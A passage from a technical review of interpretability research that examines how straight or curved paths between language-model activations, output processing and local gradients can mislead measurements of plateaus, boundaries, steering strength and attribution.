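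Janiak and colleagues also sorted a larger set of pairs by maximum slope in Qwen2-0.5B. Pairs with a slope below 1.2 consistently had the same last token, while pairs with a slope above 10 had different last tokens. They consider this quantitative support for a link with meaning, but their examples suggest a simpler explanation, that the slope depends on the last token. One low-slope pair consists of "I scattered them among the heathen, and" and "show himself unto you, my children, and", which share little besides the final "and". In most of the high-slope examples, one of the two passages ends in a line break.

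After one layer, the activation at the last position probably still depends mostly on the token at that position. Two passages with the same last token would then have activations close together, and any smooth function is nearly linear over a short enough distance. The last token could therefore explain much of the pattern, even if there are no regions of meaning.

The distinction between similar and dissimilar prompts also weakens in larger Qwen2 models. Janiak and colleagues suggest this is because more capable models make more precise predictions even for very similar prompts. This is plausible and would fit the hints that regions split during training. But it makes the claim harder to test, because an even profile then counts as evidence of shared meaning and a jump as evidence of a finer distinction. A better test would include prompts that mean nearly the same thing but call for different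 next tokens, and unrelated prompts that call for the same one.

The forum post *There are walls in language models* reports a related result for layer 40 of Gemma 3 27B. The activations of 64 prompts clustered by type of response, such as factual lists or creative stories, and pushing an activation from one cluster to another changed the behaviour abruptly. This is weak evidence about regions of meaning, because the prompts were few and designed to produce different types of response. A gap between clusters also shows only where activations lie, not how the network would respond between them.

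Finlayson and colleagues provide the best evidence for a link with meaning. They mapped Llama's response on a sphere through real activations, using the directions from English to Chinese and from English to Greek. The activations for each language fell in a separate area of low sensitivity. When they moved activations from English towards Chinese, the model's top prediction switched from English to Chinese tokens as the activations crossed between the two areas.

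Finlayson and colleagues found a similar pair of areas for refusing and complying in Llama 3 8B Instruct. When the model answered "Why is the sky blue?", they moved the activation at the first token of its response into the refusal area. The model then refused to answer, and the activations at later tokens tended to fall in the refusal area without further intervention. But the researchers had chosen the directions for their maps because those directions separate the categories, and the maps cover only a few examples. The results therefore show that regions can match broad categories along selected directions, but not that the regions between arbitrary prompts are organised by meaning.

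## When does a path give a misleading picture?

The choice of path and the way the output is processed can create a jump in a response profile that the network never learned, or hide one that it did. A straight line changes an activation's length as well as its direction, and it is one of many routes between its endpoints. Normalising, averaging or converting the output to probabilities can also change the profile's shape. When Heimersheim and Mendel first reported plateaus in GPT-2, they asked readers for "trivial explanations for these results". A short calculation shows that one such explanation, the geometry of a straight line, has far too small an effect to produce the sharpest jumps in trained models.

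### Shorter activations in the middle

Suppose $a$ and $b$ both have length $n$, and $c$ is the cosine of the angle between them. The length of a point on the straight path follows from

$$\|a+\alpha(b-a)\|_2^2 = n^2\left[1-2\alpha(1-\alpha)(1-c)\right].$$

On a straight path between two activations with the same norm $n$ and cosine similarity $c$, the norm is smallest at the midpoint, where it equals $n\sqrt{(1+c)/2}$. This is $0.71n$ if the activations are at right angles and $0.97n$ if their cosine similarity is 0.9.

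If real activations lie close to a hypersphere, most straight paths between them stay close to it only if the activations share a large common component. Janiak and colleagues instead attribute this closeness to the space having so many dimensions, but high dimension alone implies the opposite. Two independent random directions in 896 dimensions have a cosine within a few hundredths of zero, so the midpoint between them lies 29% of the way from the sphere to its center. In GPT-2 small, activations do share a large common component. Their cosine is about 0.74 after the first block, so the midpoint lies only 7% of the way to the center.

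If the distinctive parts of $a$ and $b$ are at right angles, the distinctive part of the midpoint is 29% too short, about 20 units instead of 28. The midpoint is therefore unusually close to the average activation, even though its total length looks normal.

A short activation also gives the later blocks more influence, because they add their outputs to the unscaled sum. If the sum is 0.71 of its usual length, the same block output is 1.41 times as large relative to the sum as it would usually be. Reporting the cosine of each pair is enough to show how serious the problem is.

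### Faster turning in the middle

A straight path also turns at an uneven rate. If $\Omega$ is the angle between $a$ and $b$, the direction of the activation turns by

$$\frac{\sin\Omega}{1-2\alpha(1-\alpha)(1-c)}$$

radians per unit of $\alpha$. The rate in the middle is $2/(1+c)$ times the rate at the ends, or twice as fast for activations at right angles. A network that reads only directions would then respond most in the middle, with no learned boundary.

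A "network" that only rescales its input to length 1 shows how much this affects a profile. The table gives the steepest slope of the network's relative distance, which would be 1 for a straight profile.

| Cosine between the endpoints | Length at the midpoint | Turning rate, middle to ends | Steepest slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.97 | 1.05 | 1.02 |
| 0.74 (GPT-2 small) | 0.93 | 1.15 | 1.06 |
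| 0 | 0.71 | 2 | 1.32 |
| −0.5 | 0.50 | 4 | 1.76 |

When the endpoints are at right angles, the curve is a mild S-shape. It is steeper at the start (slope 0.71) than at the end (0.50) because relative distance is measured from the first endpoint.

Janiak and colleagues found pairs in Qwen2-0.5B with slopes above 10. Rescaling alone could produce such a slope only if the two activations were almost exactly opposite, about 171° apart. The sharpest jumps therefore need another explanation, but a slope of 1.3 is not evidence of a boundary because rescaling alone could produce it.

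Plotting the response against the angle turned instead of $\alpha$ is a check that requires no new forward passes. A straight line and an arc pass through the same directions in the same order, so if only the direction matters, they give the same curve when plotted this way.

### Every curve ends at 1

The relative distance $d(\alpha)/d(1)$ always starts at 0 and ends at 1, however little the output changes. Suppose one pair's outputs are 2 units apart and its steepest relative slope is 10, while another pair's outputs are 100 units apart and its steepest relative slope is 1.2. The first profile looks much steeper, but its steepest absolute slope is only 20 units per unit of $\alpha$, compared with 120 for the second. Ranking pairs by relative slope, as Janiak and colleagues did, measures how concentrated the change is but not how large it is.

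The relative distance can also be misleading when $d(1)$ is small. If the two endpoints give nearly the same output but the path passes through a region with a different output, the relative distance can rise far above 1 before returning to 1. The output does change along the path, but the height of the peak depends on how similar the endpoint outputs are.

By contrast, the two-sided ratio used by Shinkle and Heimersheim can understate how far the output moves. The ratio stays at 0.5 as long as the output is equally far from both endpoint outputs, however large that distance becomes. They note in a footnote that two points can be far apart and still have the same relative distance. Their separate plots of the output's step sizes would show such a detour.

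### Saturated probabilities

A profile of probabilities can have two plateaus even if the logits change at a constant rate. Suppose only two tokens matter, and the logit of the second minus that of the first rises steadily from −10 to 10 along the path. The probability of the second token is

$$q(\alpha) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(20\alpha-10)}}.$$

If a logit rises linearly from −10 to 10 along the path, the corresponding probability stays below 1% for the first quarter of the path, rises with a slope of 5 at the midpoint, and exceeds 99% for the last quarter. A range of −20 to 20 would double the midpoint slope to 10. A steady change in the logit can therefore match the steepest profiles of Janiak and colleagues if the experimenter measures probabilities.

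KL divergence distorts the same path differently, producing a plateau at the start but none at the end. It reaches only 7% of its final value by the midpoint, then climbs in a nearly straight line.

Measuring the response before the final softmax, which turns logits into probabilities, avoids both effects. Janiak and colleagues did this and also found the jumps in the logit difference, so saturation at the output cannot explain them.

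Attention also contains a softmax, which turns attention scores into weights. Shinkle and Heimersheim explain that as one score rises from far below the others to far above them, its weight goes from almost 0 to almost 1, with a flat stretch at each end. Such a plateau would be a real property of the network and not an artefact of the measurement, though they did not find attention responsible for the plateaus in GPT-2 Large.

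### Averages over many pairs

Suppose every pair has a perfectly sharp jump, but the jumps are spread evenly between 20% and 80% of the way along the path. The mean profile is then a ramp with a slope of only 1.67.

The median has a less obvious flaw. Suppose 51% of pairs jump at the midpoint and 49% have straight profiles. More than half of the values are then 0 before the midpoint and 1 after it, so the median profile is a step, although almost half of the pairs have no jump. If the share of jumping pairs falls to 49%, the median profile becomes a straight line. The median of the maximum slopes behaves the same way. A small change in the mixture of pairs could therefore look like a dramatic sharpening during training.

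Janiak and colleagues guard against this by plotting the 25th and 75th percentiles of the maximum slope as well as the median. In the example, the two percentiles would be far apart whichever group had the majority. A plot of individual profiles would be even clearer.

### Points that no text produces

When two prompts differ only in their last token, each token in the vocabulary can produce only one activation at that position, because the preceding context is fixed. In Qwen2-0.5B, this gives 151,936 isolated points in an 896-dimensional space. A path between two of these points will almost certainly not pass through any of the others.

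Interpolation can create activations that no text produces. This matters little for steering, which does the same, but it matters more for claims about how the network processes text. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim raise the possibility that real activations lie on a lower-dimensional surface and that the network maps points slightly off this surface back onto it. The flat ends of a profile would then show how the network treats unrealistic activations, and the jump would show where it stops treating them like $a$.

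The profile also depends on the path. The endpoints fix the net change in the output, but another path can avoid a boundary that the straight line crosses, cross it somewhere else, or cross several others. If the output jumps along the straight line, it may still change gradually along another path between the same two activations.

### Curved routes

*Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues, 2026) gives the clearest comparison of paths. They asked Llama 3.1 8B simple questions such as "What day is four days after Monday?", with similar tasks for months, letters and ages. They averaged the layer 28 activations for each answer and fitted a smooth curve through the averages in order, which for weekdays forms a loop. They then moved from one day to another along either a straight line or the curve, using 16 prompts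 and 50 points on each path.

Along the straight line, probability jumped between non-adjacent days, which Wurgaft and colleagues call "teleportation". Near the midpoint, unrelated tokens sometimes had more probability than any single answer. Along the curve, probability moved steadily through the days in between.

They scored each path by how far its outputs strayed from those the model gives without intervention. The distance between two distributions $p$ and $q$ over the possible answers is $-\log\sum_i\sqrt{p_i q_i}$, which is zero when the two are identical. The score is the sum of the distances from each output on the path to the nearest point on a curve fitted to the model's ordinary outputs. On average, straight paths scored 2.8 times as high as curved ones, meaning their outputs were less natural.

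They also chose a natural sequence of outputs and searched for activations that would produce it. The fitted curve matched the resulting paths better than a straight line did, with an $R^2$ of 0.77 compared with 0.42 for weekdays. For ages, both fit less well, with values of 0.47 for the curve and 0.24 for the line.

The curve's advantage is partly built in, because it passes through the average activations for the intermediate answers. Saturation may also make the jumps look more abrupt than they are, since the measurements use probabilities. The main lesson for response profiles still holds, which is that the same two endpoints can have a jump on one path and a gradual, ordered transition on another. However, the tasks are unusually favorable because their answers have a known order. Wurgaft and colleagues leave more abstract concepts, such as refusal, to future work.

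A follow-up did not reproduce the advantage. Oozeer, Raval and colleagues (2026), in *Riemannian-Manifold Steering*, used the same four tasks with the Instruct version of the model. They treat steering as a search for the shortest path under a chosen definition of length. If length means distance in activation space, the answer is a straight line. If it means the total movement of the output, the length of a path is

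$$L = \int_0^1 \|J(x(\alpha))\,x'(\alpha)\|_2\,d\alpha,$$

which is the speed added up along the path. Computing the Jacobian at every point is expensive, so they trained a small network to approximate the distances between outputs. They compared the resulting path with a straight line and with a curve fitted through the average activations. Lower scores mean more natural outputs:

| Task | Wurgaft and colleagues: straight | Wurgaft and colleagues: fitted curve | Oozeer and colleagues: straight | Oozeer and colleagues: fitted curve | Oozeer and colleagues: learned path |
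|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.93 | 0.34 | 0.101 | 0.101 | 0.009 |
| Months | 1.09 | 0.36 | 0.112 | 0.115 | 0.046 |
| Letters | 6.95 | 2.42 | 0.026 | 0.023 | 0.035 |
| Ages | 13.49 | 5.21 | 0.188 | 0.208 | 0.531 |

In the follow-up, the fitted curve did no better than the straight line on three of the four tasks. The learned path was far more natural on weekdays and months but less natural on letters and ages. Even the scores for straight paths differ between the two papers by factors of 9 to about 270, so the scores are useful mainly for comparisons within each paper.

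The learned path's results probably depend less on its route than on how much of the activation was replaced. Oozeer and colleagues replaced all 4,096 numbers in the activation for the learned path, but only the part in a 64-dimensional subspace for the straight line and the fitted curve. In the weekday task, the model's top prediction was a day of the week at only 4% of the points on the straight path, so the intervention had hardly worked. In the letter and age tasks, the two simpler paths may look natural mainly because they barely moved the model from its starting point.

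Learned paths confined to the 64-dimensional subspace also failed to steer the model and scored almost the same as the straight line. This suggests that how much of the activation was replaced mattered more than the path's curvature. Oozeer and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is not like for like and propose running both straight and fitted paths through the full space. Without those controls, their results cannot show what curvature contributes.

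In *Curveball Steering*, Raval, Song and colleagues (2026) looked for curvature in activations related to traits such as power-seeking. They trained autoencoders, networks that compress activations into a few coordinates and reconstruct them. For 500 random pairs of points per trait, they divided the length of the shortest route that follows the data by the straight-line distance between the compressed coordinates. The ratios were often well above 1 and varied between traits. However, a high ratio doesn't prove curvature, because an autoencoder that merely stretched a flat surface would also change the ratio.

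They then steered two small models along curves given by a polynomial transformation of the activations. In Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, this raised the probability of power-seeking answers by 47 percentage points, compared with 16 for ordinary linear steering with a fixed vector. For rudeness in open-ended answers, linear steering did better, with 85.7 points against 26.1 on a 100-point scale. Across the two models and eight traits, the curved method did better in 10 comparisons, worse in 5 and equally well in 1, so the paper's claim that it "consistently outperforms" the linear method is too strong. The two methods also end at different activations, so a better result may come from the endpoint rather than the path. This makes the comparison weaker evidence about paths than the experiment of Wurgaft and colleagues.

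### Separating artefacts from learned structure

Untrained networks have nearly straight profiles. They are a useful but imperfect control, because training also changes the lengths of the activations and the angles between them. Comparing the cosines of these angles before and after training would show whether the geometric effects had grown.

Spherical paths remove the uneven turning and the dip in length. Shinkle and Heimersheim's arcs pass through both real activations, while Finlayson and colleagues' constant-length circles may not pass exactly through the second. Finlayson and colleagues first tried straight lines, but far out along a line the activation became so long that a group of layers added a nearly constant vector to it. The speed there no longer depends on what the network learned.

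An arc around the origin passes unrealistically close to the mean activation. With the GPT-2 small figures, its midpoint is about 22 units from the mean, only slightly farther than the straight line's 20 and still short of the usual 28. An arc around the mean would keep this distance constant.

An arc also controls the length only where the experimenter patches the activation. Shinkle and Heimersheim found that the residual stream became shorter near the boundary even though they used arcs, so the drop must have happened in later layers. A disturbance of the same size rotates a shorter vector more, which could sharpen the boundary. However, they found almost identical profiles in a version of GPT-2 Large without LayerNorm.

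Using synthetic endpoints tests whether the jump depends on real activations. Circular paths through synthetic pairs generally had no barrier, so the circular shape alone does not create one.

The unnormalised response shows whether a jump is large enough to matter, but only when compared with a reference, such as the typical distance between the outputs of unrelated prompts.

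## Why can the two measurements disagree about the same activation?

Small random perturbations measure how steeply the output changes at the activation, while path interpolation measures the total change on the way to another activation. If most of that change happens in a narrow zone far from the start, the slope at the start is almost useless for predicting it. Random noise also rarely points toward that zone, but even along the same direction the two measurements can differ by a factor of a thousand.

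### A boundary 40 units away

Suppose an activation moves along a straight path 80 units long, which is about the distance between two real activations at layer 6 of GPT-2 small. After $t$ units, the response is

$$g(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(t-40)/4}}.$$

This is a logistic curve with its boundary at 40 units and a width of 4 units. The response rises from 12% to 88% of its final value between 32 and 48 units, and is nearly flat elsewhere. Over the whole path it changes by $g(80)-g(0) = 0.9999$.

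The slope of a logistic curve is $g(1-g)$ divided by the width. At the start, $g$ is 0.000045, so the slope is 0.000011 per unit. Extrapolating this slope over 80 units gives a change of 0.0009, about 1,100 times smaller than the actual change.

Both numbers are correct. The activation is insensitive to small steps, but its output changes completely by the end of the path, so it would be a mistake to infer one result from the other. The slope at the boundary is 0.0625, about 5,500 times the slope at the start, so an experimenter who measured it there would detect the change.

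### When the slope is a good guide

How badly the slope fails depends on how narrow the boundary is compared with its distance. For a boundary of width $w$ in the middle of the path, at distance $h$ from the start, the change that the slope predicts is the true change multiplied by

$$\frac{h/w}{\sinh(h/w)}.$$

This factor is close to 1 when the width is larger than the distance, and it shrinks roughly exponentially as the boundary narrows. With the boundary still at 40 units:

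| Width | Change predicted from the slope | True change | Predicted ÷ true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.0009 | 1.00 | 0.0009 |
| 8 | 0.066 | 0.99 | 0.067 |
| 20 | 0.42 | 0.76 | 0.55 |
| 40 | 0.39 | 0.46 | 0.85 |
| 80 | 0.235 | 0.245 | 0.96 |

Moving the starting point changes the size of the error and can also reverse its direction. With the width still at 4 and the path at 80 units, the slope 20 units from the boundary gives a predicted change of 0.13, but the true change is 0.99. From 12 units away, the prediction is 0.90 and the true change is 0.95. These values are close only by coincidence, because the curve first steepens and then flattens, and the two resulting errors nearly cancel. For an activation exactly on the boundary, the predicted change is 5 and the true change is only 0.5. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) shows a case where the starting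 slope similarly overestimates the total change, for one connection between two components of a model, because the response curve flattens along the path.

For short steps, the slope's accuracy depends only on the width. Far from the boundary, the response above grows by a factor of $e$ every 4 units. The true change is therefore 1.1 times the slope's prediction after 0.8 units, 1.7 times after 4 units and about 29 times after 20 units. A distant boundary keeps the error small in absolute terms, since the response after 20 units is still below 0.01, but it does not extend the range over which the slope is accurate.

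It is sometimes possible to tell from the starting point that the slope will fail. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, compare the slope's prediction for a change $\delta$ with the next term of the Taylor series. For an output score $M$ with gradient $\nabla M$ and a matrix $H$ of second derivatives, their reliability score is

$$\tilde R = \frac{|\delta^\top H\,\delta|}{2\,|\nabla M\cdot\delta|}.$$

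If the score is far below 1, the slope is usually accurate. If the score is about 1, the error may be as large as the prediction. In the logistic example the score is 10, a clear sign that the slope may be inaccurate, even though the curve looks flat at the start.

The warning does not provide a good estimate of the true change. Adding the second-order term raises the prediction from 0.0009 to 0.01, still a hundred times too small. For large changes, Zhang and Wang split the path into equal steps and recompute both derivatives at the start of each. Ten steps give 1.00 in this example, but the method is then measuring along the path.

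The score can also miss a boundary entirely. A ReLU network is exactly linear between the points where its units switch on or off, so its second derivatives and the score are zero at almost every point, even close to a boundary. This is one reason Novak and colleagues counted switches. They treat the count as a rough counterpart of curvature, but an experimenter has to move through the space to obtain it.

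### Logistic curves in steering

The same problem arises in practice with steering, where strength is a distance along a direction. In *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026) analysed a simplified language model in which each context has its own freely chosen vector and a single linear map turns that vector into logits. They proved that the probability of the target concept follows a hyperbolic tangent of a function of the strength. A hyperbolic tangent is a shifted and rescaled logistic curve.

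They then steered eleven real models. At each strength, they sampled 32 completions for each of 12 prompts and used a second language model to check whether the concept was present. The curves were "mostly sigmoidal". In some of the exceptions, the steered model had started repeating punctuation.

These curves are evidence for the shape in the example, but not for any particular cause of it. The simplified model has no layers between the steered vector and the logits, so its S-shape comes from the softmax, which can produce flat ends by itself. Janiak and colleagues measured jumps before the softmax, so those jumps must have another cause.

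The damage from steering is an even simpler example of a misleading slope. In the simplified model, the average loss on the training text rises with the square of the steering strength at small strengths. Because the unsteered model already fits the data perfectly, the slope at zero strength is exactly zero for every steering vector and predicts no damage. Taimeskhanov and colleagues measured the loss of real models on a million tokens of web text and found the same U-shape around zero. At large strengths the loss levelled off, as the output stopped depending on the prompt.

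### Where trained networks are sensitive

If a network were about equally sensitive everywhere, a measurement at one activation would be a good guide to its sensitivity along the rest of the path. Some untrained networks come close to this. *Neural networks learn to magnify areas near decision boundaries* (Zavatone-Veth, Yang and colleagues, 2023) uses the Jacobian to compute how much a network's hidden layer expands or shrinks small volumes of its input space. In an infinitely wide network with one hidden layer and random weights, this expansion depends only on the input's distance from the origin, not on its direction.

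Training breaks this symmetry. In small networks trained to classify two-dimensional data, the expansion became largest along the boundaries between classes, and Zavatone-Veth and colleagues found similar behaviour in deeper image classifiers. An ordinary input usually lies away from those boundaries, so a local measurement around it samples a less sensitive part of the space.

Language models show a similar contrast along a path. In *Activation plateaus*, Shinkle and Heimersheim computed the Frobenius norm of the Jacobian at every step between two prompts in GPT-2 Large, separately for each layer's MLP, which seems to cause the plateaus. The norm spiked where the output changed fastest. Since the Frobenius norm measures the average response to tiny noise in all directions, random noise added there would have revealed the increased sensitivity. In this case, the place of measurement mattered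 even when the directions were random. The evidence comes from a single pair of prompts with a clear jump, and it covers individual MLPs rather than the whole remaining network.

### Speed at one activation and between two

Finlayson and colleagues provide the most direct comparison in language models, because their circular probe can make both measurements. Rotating an activation by small angles in a random direction gives ordinary random perturbations at constant length. The probe can also rotate the activation toward a second one, which gives a circular path between the two.

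The real activations came from random positions in two large text collections. The controls were the shuffled and covariance-matched ones used for pairs, plus a cruder *norm-matched* control, which combines a random direction with a realistic length.

On circles in random directions, speed was low around a real activation and peaked about 90° away. At 90°, the point on the circle has no component along the original activation, so it is a random vector with a realistic norm. Speed at a single point should therefore separate real activations from norm-matched random ones. But Finlayson and colleagues report that speed at the activation alone does not separate real activations from synthetic ones in general, presumably referring to the shuffled and covariance-matched controls. Speed is also low around these controls.

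The height of the barrier between two activations did separate real cases from synthetic ones, with an AUROC (the probability that a real case scores higher than a synthetic one) between 0.938 and 0.996. To measure a barrier, the researchers found the speed minimum near each activation and took the height of the peak between the two minima. If both activations shared one low-speed region, they set the barrier to zero.

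The two speed measurements differ in depth as well as position. For the comparison at one activation, the appendix uses the speed after a single layer, whereas the barrier test uses several layers, such as layers 16 to 19 in Llama. Boundaries sharpen as an activation passes through more layers, so part of the barrier's advantage may come from depth. In GPT-2 small, Heimersheim and Mendel could distinguish real activations from covariance-matched ones by perturbing a single activation, but they used large perturbations and measured their effect after nearly the whole model. Measuring the speed at single activations after the same four layers would show how much depth contributes.

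### A local measurement that works

*Norm growth*, the length of an activation after a layer divided by its length before it, is measured at a single activation, and it separated real from synthetic activations about as well as the barrier did. Growth was modest around real activations and much higher in regions further along the circle. Real activations often sat on a small local peak within the low-growth region. Shuffled and covariance-matched activations also fell in the low-growth region, but usually not on such a peak. A threshold on norm growth was enough to tell real from synthetic activations at many layers.

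The table compares AUROC values for real against covariance-matched activations. The norm-growth rows cover 13 layers in Llama and OLMo and 15 in Qwen.

| Measurement | Llama 3.1 8B | OLMo 3 7B | Qwen 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norm growth at one activation, best layer | 0.983 | 0.997 | 0.965 |
| Norm growth at one activation, median layer | 0.897 | 0.928 | 0.830 |
| Norm growth at one activation, worst layer | 0.555 | 0.618 | 0.478 |
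| Speed barrier between two activations | 0.963 | 0.984 | 0.938 |

The best-layer values somewhat overstate how well norm growth works, because each is the highest of 13 or 15 results on the same sample. But the median layer does well in all three models, and the weak results come mostly from the earliest and latest layers. The best layers scored between 0.990 and 1.000 against shuffled activations.

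Synthetic activations often became shorter, which is odd for a network that works by adding vectors. If a layer adds an update $r$ to an activation $x$, the squared length becomes $\|x\|^2 + 2x\cdot r + \|r\|^2$. The activation shrinks only if the cosine between $x$ and $r$ is below $-\|r\|/(2\|x\|)$, which is −0.25 for an update half as long as the activation. In Llama's 4,096 dimensions, the cosine between two random directions has a standard deviation of about 0.016. An update of that length in an unrelated direction would therefore almost never shrink the activation, so the layer must be cancelling part of it.

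Norm growth can identify real activations where speed cannot, because norm growth depends on what the layer adds, while speed depends on how the layer's output changes with direction. Two activations can have the same slope but very different updates. A measurement at one point can therefore be enough to recognise a real activation if it measures a suitable quantity. However, norm growth at $x$ cannot be used to find a boundary, because it does not measure how far $x$ can move toward another activation before the output changes.

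The result also depends on which layer is measured. When Finlayson and colleagues inserted synthetic activations into a model and tracked them through later layers, the norm growth of the synthetic activations gradually approached that of real ones. A test several layers after the insertion would therefore find less difference between the two.

### Choosing the steering strength from a profile

A speed profile should help with steering if it can locate something that the initial slope cannot. Finlayson and colleagues tested this by steering Llama 3.1 8B from English to Chinese at layer 16, with a vector computed from Wikipedia text in the two languages. Because the languages use different scripts, it is easy to check from the next token whether the steering worked.

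The experiment compared four ways of setting the strength. The untuned method adds the vector as it is. The tuned method adds a fixed multiple of it, chosen on 1,000 activations from English Wikipedia. The oracle tries different strengths on each test token and keeps the one that best avoids non-Chinese output, so its result is the best that choosing the strength can achieve.

The adaptive method works from each token's speed profile:

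- It finds the low-speed region that contains the original activation, then moves the activation to the deepest speed minimum in the Chinese direction, up to a maximum strength.
- If there is no second minimum in that direction but there is one in the opposite direction, it does not steer, because the output is often already Chinese.
- If there is no second minimum either way, it uses the tuned fixed strength. This happened for fewer than 0.5% of tokens.

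The test sets were 10,000 tokens from English Wikipedia and 10,000 from other web text. The table gives the percentages of tokens for which the model's top prediction was non-Chinese and Chinese. The rest were tokens, such as punctuation, that belong to no language.

| Strength | Non-Chinese, Wikipedia | Non-Chinese, web | Chinese, Wikipedia | Chinese, web |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned | 17.2 | 18.7 | 59.2 | 58.6 |
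| Tuned | 11.2 | 8.2 | 68.1 | 74.8 |
| Adaptive | 10.6 | 6.6 | 69.1 | 77.9 |
| Oracle | 4.4 | 3.9 | 79.1 | 82.4 |

The adaptive method beat the tuned one in every column, and when the researchers added up the probabilities of all Chinese or all non-Chinese tokens. All the differences were statistically significant. The paper's introduction reports a 19% reduction in non-Chinese tokens, which is the relative change on web text, from 8.2% to 6.6%. On Wikipedia it is about 6%. Measured against the oracle, the adaptive method removed 37% of the remaining avoidable non-Chinese predictions on web text but only 9% on Wikipedia.

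The profile may generalise better than a tuned strength, as Finlayson and colleagues infer from the larger gain on web text. But the tuned strength did not transfer badly, since it produced fewer non-Chinese tokens on web text than on held-out text from Wikipedia, the source of the tuning data. The adaptive method is also not quite "parameter-free", because it has a maximum strength and sometimes falls back on the tuned strength.

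The result shows that the profile contains useful information about distance, which a correlation between speed and language would not show. It is weaker evidence that steering works because the activation lands in the low-speed region. Unlike the tuned method, the adaptive method gives each token its own strength, which could help for other reasons. In the simplified model of Taimeskhanov and colleagues, the logits change at a constant rate and there are no plateaus before the softmax. Most tokens' probabilities still rise and then fall as the strength increases, and the peak comes at a different strength for each context. A useful control would assign the adaptive strengths to the wrong tokens, or rotate every activation by the same angle.

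The experiment also covers only one model and one language pair, in one direction. That direction may not be typical, because English occupied a much wider low-speed region than Chinese or Greek in the maps of Llama's activations. A trial counts as a success if the next token is Chinese, whether it is a fluent continuation or an irrelevant character. The speed profiles that suggested the adaptive rule came from runs without the preceding text, although the norm-growth profiles looked similar with and without it.

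## How does the same contrast appear in gradient-based attribution?

*Attribution* means dividing the credit for a network's output among the inputs or internal components that caused it. For example, each pixel might get a score in an image classifier, as might each attention head (one of the parallel units in an attention layer) in a language model. The scores that take the least compute come from the gradient at the original input, which can mislead for the same reason as the slope at the start of a path. Researchers have tried to improve on this gradient by averaging gradients along a path or over random noise, but small noise does not solve the problem of flat regions.

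### A cause with a gradient of zero

In a linear model, an input contributes its value times its coefficient. The obvious extension to a network is to multiply the gradient by the difference between the input and a reference value, the *baseline*. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, show how this fails in a network with one input and one ReLU unit:

$$f(x) = 1 - \max(0,\,1-x).$$

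The output equals $x$ up to $x = 1$ and stays at 1 after that. Moving from a baseline of 0 to $x = 2$ raises the output from 0 to 1, so the attribution to $x$ should be 1. But the gradient at $x = 2$ is zero, so the attribution computed from it is also zero. This is *saturation*, in which an input has already had its full effect and small changes to it no longer affect the output. Using the gradient at the baseline also gives the wrong attribution, because multiplying that gradient of 1 by the distance of 2 gives 2, twice the true change.

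Their solution, *integrated gradients*, averages the gradient along the straight line from the baseline $x'$ to the input $x$. The attribution to coordinate $i$ is

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x_i')\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F(x'+\alpha(x-x'))}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha .$$

In the example, the gradient is 1 on the first half of the line and 0 on the second, so its average is 0.5. Multiplying by the distance of 2 gives 1, the correct answer.

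The method always gets the total right, a property called *completeness*:

$$\sum_i \mathrm{IG}_i(x) = F(x) - F(x').$$

This is the path-integral identity for a single output number, with the total change divided among the coordinates. Sundararajan and colleagues approximate the integral with a sum over 20 to 300 points. Five evenly spaced points ending at $x$ would give 0.8 in the example, because only two of them fall on the sloping half. One can check whether there are enough points by comparing the sum of the attributions with the true change in output.

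### Averaging over noise instead

Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, average the gradient over random noise around the input:

$$\hat M(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} \nabla F(x+\varepsilon_j), \qquad \varepsilon_j \sim \mathcal N(0,\sigma^2 I).$$

In the one-variable example, a draw has a non-zero gradient only if the noise pushes $x$ from 2 to below 1. The expected gradient is therefore $\Phi(-1/\sigma)$, where $\Phi$ is again the normal cumulative distribution function. Smilkov and colleagues found that noise of 10% to 20% of the range of input values worked well. If the range is 0 to 2, that means a $\sigma$ between 0.2 and 0.4:

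| Method | Average gradient | Average gradient × distance of 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient at the input | 0 | 0 |
| SmoothGrad, $\sigma = 0.2$ | 0.0000003 | 0.0000006 |
| SmoothGrad, $\sigma = 0.4$ | 0.006 | 0.012 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.5 | 1 |

Smilkov and colleagues saw little improvement beyond 50 draws. With $\sigma = 0.2$, the gradient would almost certainly be exactly zero at all 50 draws, and with $\sigma = 0.4$ it would be zero at all 50 about 73% of the time.

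Larger noise does reach the slope, but the average gradient still does not measure the change from the baseline. As $\sigma$ grows, the share of draws below 1 approaches half, so the average gradient approaches 0.5. That happens to match integrated gradients at $x = 2$, but at $x = 3$ the limit is still 0.5, which gives an attribution of 1.5 for a change of 1. Large noise also pushes pixel values outside their valid range. *AdaptGrad* (2024) argues that this causes some of the noise left in SmoothGrad's maps and proposes an adaptive sampling scheme in response.

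SmoothGrad addressed a different problem. Smilkov and colleagues found that a pixel's gradient can fluctuate sharply between two images that look identical to a person and that the network classifies correctly. SmoothGrad averages gradients to smooth out these fluctuations. They treated saturation as a separate issue and tried combining SmoothGrad with integrated gradients. Nobody knew the correct attributions, so they compared the maps by eye. In 200 randomly chosen images, they judged SmoothGrad's maps more coherent than those from integrated gradients or the plain gradient.

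SmoothGrad also differs from the noise experiments on activations, which measure how far the output moves. It averages signed gradients, so opposite slopes cancel.

### One gradient for every component

Researchers often use attribution in language models to find *circuits*, small sets of components and connections that account for a model's behaviour on a task. Activation patching can test each component, but every test requires another forward pass. GPT-2 small has 32,491 connections, or *edges*, between its attention heads and MLPs. Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, has 2.7 billion neuron activations to test on a 1,024-token prompt.

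*Attribution patching* estimates all of these effects together. If a component has activation $a$ on the original prompt and $b$ on a contrasting one, the estimated effect of replacing $a$ with $b$ is

$$\hat\Delta = \nabla M(a)\cdot(b-a),$$

where $M$ is a score such as the difference between two logits. Two forward passes supply the activations and one backward pass supplies every gradient. The direction comes from data, but the sensitivity comes from a single point, so a component on a plateau can look unimportant even if replacing it would change the answer.

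In *AtP*, Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) studied these false negatives in Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters. They cared less about false positives, because a researcher can find those by patching the highest-scoring components exactly, but may never patch a component whose score is wrongly low.

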